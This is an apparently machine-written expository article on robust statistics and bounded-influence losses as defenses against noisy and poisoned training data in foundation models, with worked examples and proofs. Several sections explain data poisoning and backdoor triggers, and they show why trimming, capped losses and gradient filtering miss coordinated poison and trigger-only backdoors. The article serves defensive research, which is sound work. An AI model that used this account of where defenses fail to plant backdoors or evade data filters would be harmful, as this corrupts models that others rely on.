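# Robust statistics and bounded-influence losses as defenses in foundation model training

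## Outliers, influence and how foundation models learn from data

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. It took shape in the 1960s around small problems, such as finding the center of a set of measurements when a few of them contain copying errors. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on very broad data, usually text or images, and then adapted to many uses. Training is also a form of estimation, because an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model fits the data. Some of those data are wrong, and an attacker may have planted some for the model to learn from, so researchers are interested in applying the tools of robust statistics to large models.

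Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, concluded from error rates in several fields that data usually contain 5 to 10 percent wrong values. The rate was 8 to 12 percent in a spot check of one clinic's medical data and ranged from under 1 to 20 percent in industrial data. Among seismogram readings, 5 percent were certainly wrong and another 2 percent were suspected to be.

### Five readings, one of them wrong

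Suppose a laboratory measures the same quantity five times and gets 9, 10, 10, 11 and 10. The mean is 10, and so is the median, the middle value when the readings are sorted. If a clerk mistypes the last reading as 1000, the mean jumps to 208, which is far from every reading, but the median stays at 10. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the other three is 10.33.

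The bad reading is easy to spot and delete by eye, but harder to catch by formula. The 1000 inflates the standard deviation to about 443, so it sits only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the common rule of discarding anything more than three standard deviations out would keep it. Loh (2025) explains in *Short course on robust statistics* that outliers are hard to recognize without a fairly robust estimate to begin with, and that several of them can mask one another. A robust measure of spread, such as the median distance from the median, works better. That distance is 1 in this example, and the bad reading lies 990 times as far from the median.

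The standard description of such data goes back to Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). In his contamination model the data come from a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

F₀ is the distribution of the good data, H can be any distribution, and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of the data that is wrong or planted. In the example, ε is one fifth and H puts all its weight on 1000. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses a harsher version, in which an adversary inspects the clean sample and then replaces any ε share of it. That adversary can remove the most useful good examples as well as add bad ones.

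To handle contaminated data, Huber proposed a family of estimates intermediate between the mean and the median. They are M-estimators, meaning that each is the value θ that minimizes a sum of losses over the observations, Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ), for some chosen function ρ. Squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median. Huber's loss is squared near zero and linear further out: for a threshold k, ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 when |r| > k.

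With k = 1.5, the Huber estimate for the five readings is 10.375. The slope of the loss, usually written ψ, is the pull that each observation exerts on the estimate, and the pulls sum to zero at the minimum. The four good readings pull with −1.375, −0.375, −0.375 and +0.625, for a total of −1.5. The bad reading would pull with 989.625 under squared loss, but Huber's loss caps its pull at 1.5, which cancels the other four.

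### Influence and breakdown

The influence function makes this idea of pull precise. Write T(F) for the estimate that a method T gives on data with distribution F. Now move a tiny share t of the data to the point x, and divide the change in the estimate by t:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

where Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. For the mean it equals x minus the mean, which grows forever as x moves away. For an M-estimator it is proportional to ψ, so a loss with a capped slope gives bounded influence: no single observation, however extreme, can move the estimate by more than a fixed amount. Change the 1000 to a million and the mean goes to 200,008. The Huber estimate is still 10.375.

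Later work on neural networks borrows mostly from the four losses in the table. The last is John Tukey's "biweight" loss, shown with a cutoff of 5. Its pull is r(1 − (r/5)²)² up to the cutoff and zero beyond it.

| Loss | Pull at distance 1 | Pull at distance 3 | Pull at distance 990 | Estimate for the five readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 3 | 990 | 208 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
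| Huber, threshold 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.375 |
| Tukey, cutoff 5 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 0 | 10 |

With squared loss, a plot of an example's pull on the estimate against its distance from the estimate is a straight line that never levels off. With absolute loss, the plot is a step, at −1 on one side of the estimate and +1 on the other. With Huber's loss, it is a sloping line that flattens at both ends. With Tukey's, it rises almost like the squared-loss line at first, peaks a little over 2 units out, returns to zero at 5 and stays there. Statisticians call a loss like Tukey's redescending because its pull falls back to zero for examples that are extreme enough.

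Redescending losses have a good record on small samples. A Princeton study of 1971 simulated about 70 estimators under about 20 error distributions. Hampel, who took part in the seminar behind it, reports that Huber's estimators and trimmed means did quite well but lost accuracy needlessly wherever very distant outliers could occur, and that redescending estimators did better there. However, the result of a redescending estimator can depend on where the search starts, as the five readings show. If the search for the Tukey estimate starts at 1000 instead of near 10, it stays there, because the four good readings are too far away to influence it. The total loss is lower at 10, but an algorithm that only moves downhill from its current position will not get there, and neural networks are trained with algorithms of roughly this kind.

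Influence describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data. For larger shares, the relevant measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. With five readings, it takes one bad reading to do this to the mean, two for the trimmed mean (which becomes 340 when two readings are 1000), and three for the median or the Huber estimate. In large samples, the breakdown point is zero for the mean, one half for the median, and, for a trimmed mean, the share it drops from each end.

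A high breakdown point gives less protection than it seems to, because small shifts in an estimate don't count as breakdown. Suppose the clerk had typed 11 in place of the last 10. The mean would be 10.2, which is enough for an attacker who wanted a slightly higher estimate, and no test could detect the change.

On simple problems, robust methods lose very little efficiency, which measures how well an estimate uses the data compared with the best possible one. Hampel cites Tukey's calculations for normal data in which up to a tenth of the observations have three times the normal spread. At a tenth, the mean's efficiency is down to about 70 percent, while a mean that trims 6 percent from each end stays above roughly 95 percent over the whole range, clean data included. But Hampel also says that robust methods do not apply to estimating average income, where the extreme values are genuine and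 belong in the answer. Foundation models are at least partly in the same position, because their training data includes rare but correct examples.

### Three stages of training, and what counts as wrong in each

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training compares those probabilities with real text and adjusts the parameters slightly along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest.

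In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. A wrong example here is text that should not have been in the collection, such as garbled characters, a page of false statements or a document that somebody planted. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trace garbled text to decoding errors, abandoned websites and sites' anti-crawling measures. They note that the Chinese text used to build the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o contained a considerable amount of nonsense. They model the data as Huber's mixture, with clean text as F₀ and noise as H.

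The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. It uses the same next-token loss, which developers normally apply only to the answer. Bad data at this stage includes incorrect answers and harmful answers presented as ones to imitate. Worked solutions may run to thousands of tokens, so an otherwise good answer can also contain one bad step. The contamination fraction therefore depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If every tenth solution in a data set contains one false line, 10 percent of the examples are bad, but only a tiny share of the tokens are.

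In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer then trains the model to favor the marked answers, either directly or through a separate reward model that scores answers. The typical wrong example is a flipped comparison, where the person or model marked the worse answer.

### Why the standard loss is not robust

In the first two stages the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy:

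NLL = − Σ log p(yₜ | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each token in the data and sums the results. This token is called "correct" in the literature, which only means that it appears in the data. Minimizing NLL is M-estimation, and the loss has no upper limit. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the loss, one with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6, and one with probability one in a million adds 13.8. A token with probability zero would make the sum infinite, so any model with a finite loss assigns some probability to every token in its data, including junk.

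Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, so it can never exceed 1 (Li, Qiu and colleagues, *Beyond Log Likelihood*, 2025). *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) describes a gradient that goes to infinity as p approaches zero, and *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "arbitrarily large gradient" from a confidently mislabeled point. Both descriptions are correct for the gradient with respect to p, which is −1/p. But the network outputs logits, and softmax multiplies that gradient by p(1 − p), which reduces its size to 1 − p.

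At the logits, then, NLL resembles Huber's loss more than squared loss. The gradient on the target token's logit has magnitude 0.5 when the model gives that token a probability of one half, 0.99 at one in a hundred and 0.999999 at one in a million. Because this magnitude is capped but never declines as the probability falls, the least probable tokens all have nearly the maximum effect, whether they are typing errors, false answers or valuable new facts. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that when a pretrained image model confidently contradicts a label, the label is probably wrong, yet NLL pushes hardest on these examples, raising the wrong class and lowering the right one. The common preference losses behave similarly. They take minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded verdict, so a flipped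 comparison produces the largest gradient when the model was confident in the opposite verdict.

Capping the gradient at the logits does not cap the gradient at the parameters. In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient for one example is the error multiplied by the input x, so a large input gives a large gradient even when the error is modest. Hampel called this part of an observation's effect the "influence of position". In a language model, the gradient on the last layer is the error at the logits multiplied by the layer's input, and for earlier layers the weights in between multiply it again. The loss does not limit the size of these inputs or weights. Capping the slope of the loss therefore bounds only part of an example's influence, so some methods shorten each example's whole gradient instead.

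If the same context occurs many times in the data and 5 percent of its continuations are wrong, the probabilities that minimize NLL give the wrong continuations 5 percent. This is how a mean behaves, and it is fairly harmless in that context because the right answer still dominates. But if a context occurs only in bad examples, the best-fitting model learns the wrong continuation, however small ε is over the whole data set.

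Li and colleagues study a family of redescending alternatives, (1 − p^α)/α, which turns into NLL as α goes to zero. Its pull on the correct logit is p^α(1 − p). At α = 1 the loss is one minus the plain probability, and the pull peaks at 0.25 for p = 0.5 and vanishes as p goes to zero. The loss in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* is the same family with α written as 1 − q. The plain-probability loss has the same problem as in the example of the five readings. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00002, so every token looks like an outlier and the loss exerts almost no pull. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in image classifiers trained with mean absolute error, which for a classifier amounts to the plain-probability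 loss. Mean absolute error resists wrong labels much better than NLL but trains more slowly and tends to underfit.

### Four kinds of bad data

Whether these defenses help depends on how the bad data got there. Random noise, such as garbled web text, has no pattern to learn beyond the frequency of its tokens. Its loss therefore stays high throughout training, making it the closest equivalent to the outlier of 1000 among the readings.

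Label noise consists of wrong labels or answers that arise by accident, such as a mislabeled photograph, an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, or a careless comparison. Each one looks like ordinary data, so a loss can discount it only if the model already favors the right answer. Repeated errors, such as those from many annotators who share a misconception, may not look like errors.

The other two kinds are poisoning, bad training data that somebody places on purpose. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class it with the attacks that reach a model through data, and note that it can also make it easier to find out which examples a model trained on. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to lower the model's general quality, which is a type of "availability" attack. Robust statistics studies this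 kind of attacker, and a competent one avoids obviously extreme values. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that outliers that act together often have a lower loss than the real data, because they pull the fitted model toward themselves. When that happens, capping or trimming by loss discounts real data instead of the outliers.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attacker pairs the trigger with the desired response in some training examples, then puts the trigger in an input to the finished model. NIST lists separately the targeted attacks that aim at a few chosen inputs without a trigger, but they pose much the same problem for a defender. The breakdown point is nearly irrelevant here because the trigger occurs only in bad examples and performance on ordinary inputs need not change at all. A defense would have to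 limit the influence of a few mutually consistent examples on one narrow behavior, and neither the breakdown point nor average accuracy measures that influence.

According to NIST, the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers expect, and most mitigations are justified by test results that a new attack may overturn. Someone training a model needs to know which of these tools helps against which kind of bad data, and how much correct but unusual data each one discounts.

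## Proofs that trimming, bounding and filtering limit the damage

For fairly simple models, training can provably come close to the right answer even when a fixed share of the examples is wrong. Methods with such proofs include dropping the examples with the highest loss, capping each example's loss, and dropping examples whose gradients share an unusual direction. All the proofs rest on assumptions about the data and the model, and for a large language model most of those assumptions either fail or can't be checked.

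### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

A trimmed loss is a training loss summed only over the examples the model currently fits best. Write f(s; θ) for the loss on example s with parameters θ, and a for the share of the n examples to keep. The ideal trimmed estimate solves

min over θ, and over sets S of a·n examples, of Σ f(s; θ) for s in S

Checking every possible set is hopeless, and the exact problem is hard even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, alternate between the two choices instead:

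1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the loss on every example and keep the share a with the lowest losses.
3. Retrain on the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Given the five readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000, an algorithm that keeps four of them starts with the mean of all five, 208, as its estimate. The 1000 is 792 away from that estimate and the others are 197 to 199 away, so the algorithm drops the 1000. The next estimate is the mean of the remaining four, 10.

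The main theorem of Shen and Sanghavi covers linear regression. In the clean examples, the output is y = φ(x)·θ* + noise, where φ(x) is a known list of d features, θ* is the true parameter vector and the noise has spread σ. In the bad examples, an adversary may set the output to anything. If the algorithm keeps a smaller share than the clean share, 1 − ε, then with high probability each round satisfies

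‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ ½‖θₜ − θ*‖ + cσ + (a term that vanishes as n grows)

for some constant c. The error at least halves each round until the noise term takes over. If it starts at 16 and cσ is 0.5, the bound falls to 8.5, then 4.75, and levels off at 1.

The proof uses a counting argument. The algorithm keeps fewer examples than there are clean ones, so for each bad example it keeps, it leaves out a clean one with an equal or higher loss. The bad example's error therefore can't be larger than that of the clean example it displaced. Since the loss on a clean example depends only on its noise and on how far θₜ is from θ*, the bad example's influence weakens as the estimate improves.

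A developer has to know a lower bound on the clean share to use this result. If 10 percent of the data are bad and the algorithm keeps 95 percent, then at least one in 19 of the kept examples is bad. The theorem still holds if the algorithm keeps much less, but this throws away good data. The clean share must also exceed a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The theorem also requires "regular" features, meaning that every large subset of the examples covers all directions of the feature space about equally well. A backdoor trigger breaks this condition if it has its own feature and appears only in planted examples, because the clean examples then contain no information about the weight on that feature.

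The restriction to bad outputs matters even more, because trimming can fail when the inputs are bad too. Suppose the model is y = θx, with four good examples at x = 1, y = 1 and one bad example at x = 100, y = 0. Least squares gives θ = 0.0004, because the extreme input makes the line almost flat. The bad example then has an error of only 0.04 while each good one has an error of nearly 1, so trimming drops a good example and keeps the bad one, and retraining makes the fit slightly worse. An attacker who writes a whole document controls both inputs and outputs, since every token in it is a target and also part of the context for later tokens.

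Shen and Sanghavi note that their estimate is not consistent, meaning that it need not converge to θ* even with unlimited data. Some bad outputs fall within the ordinary noise, so trimming by loss cannot identify them. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) showed in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* that the remaining error can be much smaller than the earlier theorem allowed. For linear regression with normal noise, they prove a bound of order σε log(1/ε), whereas earlier analyses of this kind of trimming had given σ. Ignoring constants, the new bound is 0.046σ at ε = 1 percent, and no method can do better than order σε.

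The version that Awasthi and colleagues analyze first discards the share ε of examples with the largest outputs, then alternates as before. Their results extend to several other generalized linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. One of these is logistic regression, a one-layer classifier. If an adversary can corrupt inputs too, the method also needs a filter on the inputs, and the developer must know the covariance of the clean inputs, which nobody knows for web text.

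Large models train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch, rather than in repeated full rounds. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) puts the trimming inside each update. The algorithm draws a batch, marks the examples with the lowest losses as eligible, and takes a step on one eligible example chosen at random. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima), the paper proves that the expected squared distance from the right answer shrinks by a constant factor per step. The method can tolerate a few bad examples among the eligible ones, because an example's low loss also limits the size of its gradient.

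This guarantee requires large batches. In each batch, the eligible examples and the rejected ones must each outnumber all the bad examples in the data set, so the batch must contain more than twice that many examples. With a billion documents of which 0.1 percent are bad, the algorithm would have to screen over two million documents for each step. For smaller batches, Haddock and colleagues prove a weaker result, which depends on the chance of picking a bad example and leaves some error.

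The proof also assumes that the best parameters fit every clean example perfectly. Clean text never satisfies this, because many contexts have several correct continuations. Haddock and colleagues expect that a nonzero loss at the optimum would at worst leave a residual error, but they haven't proved it. They also found that the strictest setting, always choosing the example with the lowest loss in the batch, often stalls training because the algorithm keeps picking examples that the model has already learned.

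### Losses with a ceiling

A developer can instead leave all the examples in and change the loss. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a simple condition under which random label noise makes no difference to the best model. For a classifier with K classes, let L(i) be the loss on some input if its label is i. The loss is symmetric if

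L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C

with the same constant C for every input and every model.

Now suppose the noise is uniform: each label is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1. If the true label is y, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)L(y) + [ε/(K − 1)]·[C − L(y)] = εC/(K − 1) + [1 − εK/(K − 1)]·L(y)

The first term on the right is the same for every model, and the second is the clean loss times a number that is positive whenever ε < (K − 1)/K. Below that threshold, models rank in the same order under the noisy loss as under the clean loss. With 10 classes and 40 percent wrong labels, the noisy loss is a constant plus 0.56 times the clean loss. The threshold for 10 classes is 90 percent, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common one.

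Absolute error satisfies the condition. It sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the labeled class and 0 for the rest), which gives 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the labeled class. The sum of this loss over all K possible labels is always 2K − 2. NLL does not satisfy the condition, because its sum over the labels depends on the model's predictions.

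A language model that minimizes expected absolute error puts all its probability on the most common next word and loses the rest of the distribution, which is not what a developer wants. If a context continues with "the" 60 percent of the time and "a" 40 percent, the model gives "the" a probability of 1, whereas minimizing NLL recovers the 60–40 split. Uniform noise doesn't change which word is most common, which is why absolute error is so robust.

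The guarantee also weakens when the noise is not uniform. If the error rate varies from input to input, Ghosh and colleagues' proof that the minimizer stays the same requires the best clean loss to be zero. Otherwise, they can only bound the clean loss of the model trained on noisy labels. If every context had the 60–40 split, the best clean loss would be 0.8. With a large vocabulary and error rates of up to 40 percent, the bound would then be about 1.33, out of a maximum of 2. Their theorem for noise that depends on the true class also requires the best clean loss to be zero, and each wrong label must be rarer than the right one. None of the theorems helps against a trigger that occurs only in planted examples, because the error rate on those examples is 100 percent.

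Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

L = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

This is the redescending family that Li and colleagues later studied, with q in place of their α, and it runs from NLL as q approaches 0 to half the absolute error at q = 1. In between it is not symmetric, but its sum over the labels stays within fixed limits. From those limits Zhang and Sabuncu show that uniform noise raises the clean loss of the best model by at most

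ε(K^(1−q) − 1) / [q(K − 1 − εK)]

With 10 classes, 40 percent noise and q = 0.7, this is 0.11, against a maximum possible loss of 1.43.

They also tried a truncated version of the loss, which is flat below a chosen probability such as 0.5. Examples below the cutoff have no gradient, so this amounts to trimming by a fixed probability instead of a fixed share of examples. Early in training, nearly every example can fall below the cutoff, so they advise against using the truncated loss from the start.

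### Why these losses stall with a large vocabulary

The symmetry theorem concerns the best possible model, but training may never get near it because redescending losses give an untrained model very small gradients. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct logit, p^q(1 − p), at a starting probability of 1/K. The last column gives Zhang and Sabuncu's bound for 100,000 classes with 40 percent uniform noise, as a share of the largest possible loss.

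| Loss | Pull, 10 classes | Pull, 1,000 classes | Pull, 100,000 classes | Worst damage from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (q → 0) | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | no bound |
| q = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 21% |
| q = 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.0003 | 0.02% |
| q = 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |

If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a common size, and training moves only the correct logit with a step size of 1, raising p from 0.00001 to one half takes 12 or 13 steps with NLL, about 4,500 with q = 0.7 and about 100,000 with q = 1. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this. At q = 1, the gradient on that logit grows 25,000-fold by the time p reaches one half, so a rate suited to the start would then be far too large, and pretraining from scratch with this loss would effectively stall.

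The effect appears even with 100 classes, where Zhang and Sabuncu found that absolute error did worse after 2,000 passes through the data than NLL did after seven. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) likewise traces the underfitting to the tiny weights examples get at the start of training when there are many classes. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, explain it by the spread of logits in a newly initialized network. That spread is about the same for any number of classes, but the range of logits in which a bounded loss has a useful gradient moves further from these initial values as the number of classes grows.

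Their remedy is to add a constant to the correct class's logit during training. For absolute error, the constant is just large enough to bring that class's average starting probability to 0.15. With this change, models trained with several bounded losses could learn a data set with 1,000 classes. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the constant would be about 10, which could cause trouble in a language model. A correct token whose probability is 0.99 with the constant has a probability of only about 0.004 without it, so the loss would be close to its minimum while the model's own probabilities were still poor. This matters less for a classifier that reports only its top class than for a model that generates text by sampling.

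Fine-tuning avoids much of the problem, since a pretrained model already gives many of the correct tokens a high probability.

### Filtering by the direction of the gradients

Coordinated bad examples can have low losses, like the example at x = 100 above, but they still have to pull on the model to change it. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the Sever algorithm to look for that pull:

1. Train the model as usual on the current data.
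2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Put these centered gradients in a matrix, one row per example, and find its top singular vector v. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its centered gradient's component along v.
5. Stop if the scores are low enough overall. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, drop every example at or above it, and go back to step 1.

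In the example with y = θx, the gradient at the fitted θ is about −1 for each good example and +4 for the bad one, which gives scores of 1 and 16. Dropping the example with the highest score removes the bad one, and retraining gives θ = 1. In experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random threshold with a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the highest scores each round. This may take several rounds, because some bad examples get high scores only after others have been removed.

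The filter limits how far bad examples can shift the average gradient. Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and a share ε of bad examples all pull in the same direction with strength M. They shift the average gradient by about εM and add about εM² to the variance in that direction. They get past the filter only if the added variance is at most around σ², which limits M to about σ/√ε and the shift to about σ√ε.

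Filtering gradients by length is much less effective. With d parameters, a clean gradient with spread σ in every direction is about σ√d long. Bad gradients can be that long without standing out, so the shift can reach εσ√d. For a billion parameters and ε = 1 percent, this is 316σ, compared with 0.1σ for Sever.

The theorem proves that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss over clean data has size at most of order σ√ε, plus whatever error ordinary training leaves. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If the loss is convex, the model's loss is therefore close to the lowest achievable. The theorem also covers neural networks, but there a small gradient is weak evidence of a good model, because poor models can have small gradients too.

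It is even less informative about backdoors. The true average loss covers only clean data, so a model could carry a working backdoor and still have a gradient of exactly zero on that loss.

The filter also removes clean data. On average it drops at least as many bad examples as clean ones, but the proof allows for unlucky runs in which it removes clean examples amounting to up to 10ε of the data. At ε = 1 percent, that could be a tenth of the data set. Each round also requires retraining the model, which would be extremely expensive for pretraining.

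The bound σ on the spread of clean gradients has to hold in every direction and at every setting of the parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the others. In a web corpus, documents in a less common language could easily create one of these high-variance directions, and the filter would flag them as suspicious.

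### How many examples the theorems need

Sever's error bound does not depend on the number of parameters d, but the number of examples it needs grows with d, because the theorem requires the average gradient of the good examples to be close to its true value at every parameter setting. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) corrected a mistake in the original calculation, which raised the sample size from order dL²/(εσ²) to order dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴, where L is the largest amount by which any one clean gradient can differ from the average. If clean gradients have spread σ in every direction, L is at least about σ√d, so the second term grows at least as fast as d³.

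Gao and colleagues then proved a better result with a different algorithm, which filters the gradients at every training step instead of waiting until the end. For convex losses, its excess loss over the best possible model is of order

Dσ(√ε + √(d/n))

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. The first term comes from the bad data. The second is ordinary statistical error, which would be there with clean data too, and it drops to the level of the first when n reaches about d/ε. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better over this whole class of problems.

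The next table gives the number of examples for ε = 1 percent, ignoring constants. A model with 4,096 parameters could be a single output attached to a frozen network, and one with a billion parameters is a small language model.

| Result | What it covers | Formula | 4,096 parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Sanghavi | Linear regression, bad outputs | d log d | 34,000 | 21 billion |
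| Awasthi and colleagues | Generalized linear models, bad outputs | d/ε² | 41 million | 10 trillion |
| Gao and colleagues | Convex losses, any bad examples | d/ε | 410,000 | 100 billion |

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, split into documents of 1,000 tokens each, has 10 billion documents. At ε = 1 percent, that is a tenth of the d/ε documents required for a billion parameters and a thousandth of those required for 100 billion. Lower contamination widens the gap, because the theorem then guarantees a smaller error and requires more data to do so. At ε = 0.1 percent, the billion-parameter model would need a trillion documents. Counting tokens instead of documents doesn't close the gap, because the tokens in a document are not independent of one another and whoever plants a document controls all of them.

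This theory can't settle whether filtering would work on large models. The term √(d/n) remains even when ε is zero, so with more parameters than documents the formula guarantees almost nothing about training on clean data, yet large models plainly do learn from such data. Their losses are also not convex. The theory evidently leaves out whatever makes large networks learn so well.

The proofs come closest to applying when a developer freezes a network and trains only a small final layer. Shen and Sanghavi suggest treating φ(x) as the output of the frozen layers. It is realistic to train such a final layer on a few hundred thousand labeled examples, but the proofs cover only that layer, and any backdoor in the frozen layers remains.

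## Proofs of the limits: varied data and heavy tails

If honest data vary a lot, or if a few extreme but correct examples carry much of the information, no algorithm can remove all the error that bad data cause. This is because two different mixtures of honest and bad data can produce exactly the same data set.

### When honest contributors disagree

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, consider a group of contributors, a share ε of whom are attackers who may submit anything. Each contributor supplies a vector, for instance the gradient of the loss on their own data, and no vector is longer than Δ. The developer wants the mean of the honest vectors but does not know who is honest. For every method of estimating that mean, there is a data set and a choice of honest group for which the estimate is off by at least

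εΔ/(1 − ε)

Here Δ stands for how much honest contributors may differ, since two vectors of length Δ can lie up to 2Δ apart.

The proof needs only two groups. Suppose 100 people complete the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is". Ninety write "Roger Federer" and ten write "Serena Williams", and the developer knows that ten of the 100 are attackers. If the attackers are the ten who wrote "Williams", her share among honest people is zero. But the attackers could be ten of the people who wrote "Federer", trying to make a real minority look smaller. In that case, ten of the 90 honest people chose Williams, a share of 11 percent.

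The data are identical in both cases. A method that answers zero is 11 percentage points off in the second case. The best compromise is to answer 5.6 percent, which is 5.6 points off in both cases. (With the two answers coded as −1 and +1, Δ is 1 and the formula gives 0.11, which is the same error on a scale twice as wide.) Trimming in effect always assumes the first case, because it treats the minority as wrong.

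For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious contributor in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the squared error at a million or more, taking Δ to be about the square root of the number of parameters. A squared error of a million spread over a trillion parameters is a typical error of only 0.001 on each, where a single contributor's values are around 1. Whether that matters depends on the size of the honest mean. Late in training the honest gradients mostly cancel, so an error of a thousandth of Δ could be larger than their mean.

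### From averages to language models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem should apply to large models. First, training repeatedly averages gradients, so an error in the average becomes an error in the update. Second, estimating a mean is itself a learning problem, with squared loss, so a method that is robust on every learning problem would have to be robust on this one.

The second argument rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that next-word prediction is one of the hard cases. Someone who poisons a web corpus submits text and can't freely choose the gradient it produces. Earlier work cited by El-Mhamdi and colleagues shows how to turn any gradient attack on linear or logistic regression into an equally harmful data set, but the proof relies on convexity, which deep networks lack. The theorem is also about distance between vectors, but developers care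 about what the model writes, and very different parameters can produce the same text.

The kind of disagreement in the data also matters. A French page and an English page produce gradients in different directions, but one model can fit both because the context reveals the language, whereas no single answer fits both tennis camps. Some apparent disagreement is only sampling noise, which shrinks as each contributor supplies more data. If gradients have standard deviation σ in each of d directions, the average over a contributor's m examples differs from the true mean by about σ√(d/m), which is 1,000σ for a billion parameters and a thousand examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be made secure if most contributors are honest, all honest ones draw from the same distribution, and each supplies enough data. They argue that honest contributors of text never share a distribution,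 since readers can often guess who wrote a message from its style.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object to the assumptions behind earlier bounds of this type and call the bounds "essentially vacuous". Those bounds assume that honest gradients differ by at most a fixed amount at every setting of the parameters, which fails even for linear regression. If one contributor holds the point x = 1, y = 0 and another holds x = 0, y = 1, their gradients at slope θ are θ and 0, and the gap grows without limit. Allouah and colleagues let the average squared difference grow to G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average honest gradient. G is the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B controls how fast disagreement grows away from it. For bowl-shaped losses with curvature of at least μ, they prove that the excess loss of any method can be as large as

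(G²/8μ) · ε/(1 − (2 + B²)ε)

With B² = 2, the second factor is 0.17 when ε is 10 percent and 6 when ε is 24 percent. At 25 percent, no guarantee is possible. In general, the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), below the usual one half. This matched a test on images of handwritten digits in which each honest machine held examples of only one digit. All four robust averaging rules failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the machines. The more realistic assumptions therefore lower the breakdown point, although the formula gives a small error when G is small. For text, G can't be zero as long as people complete the same sentence differently.

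Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study weaker attackers, who can mislabel their own data but must otherwise follow the training procedure. Wrong labels can shift a gradient by only a limited amount. If honest data vary enough, the plain mean then has an error of the best possible order and beats the robust rules, because discounting unusual honest contributors adds more error than resisting the attack removes.

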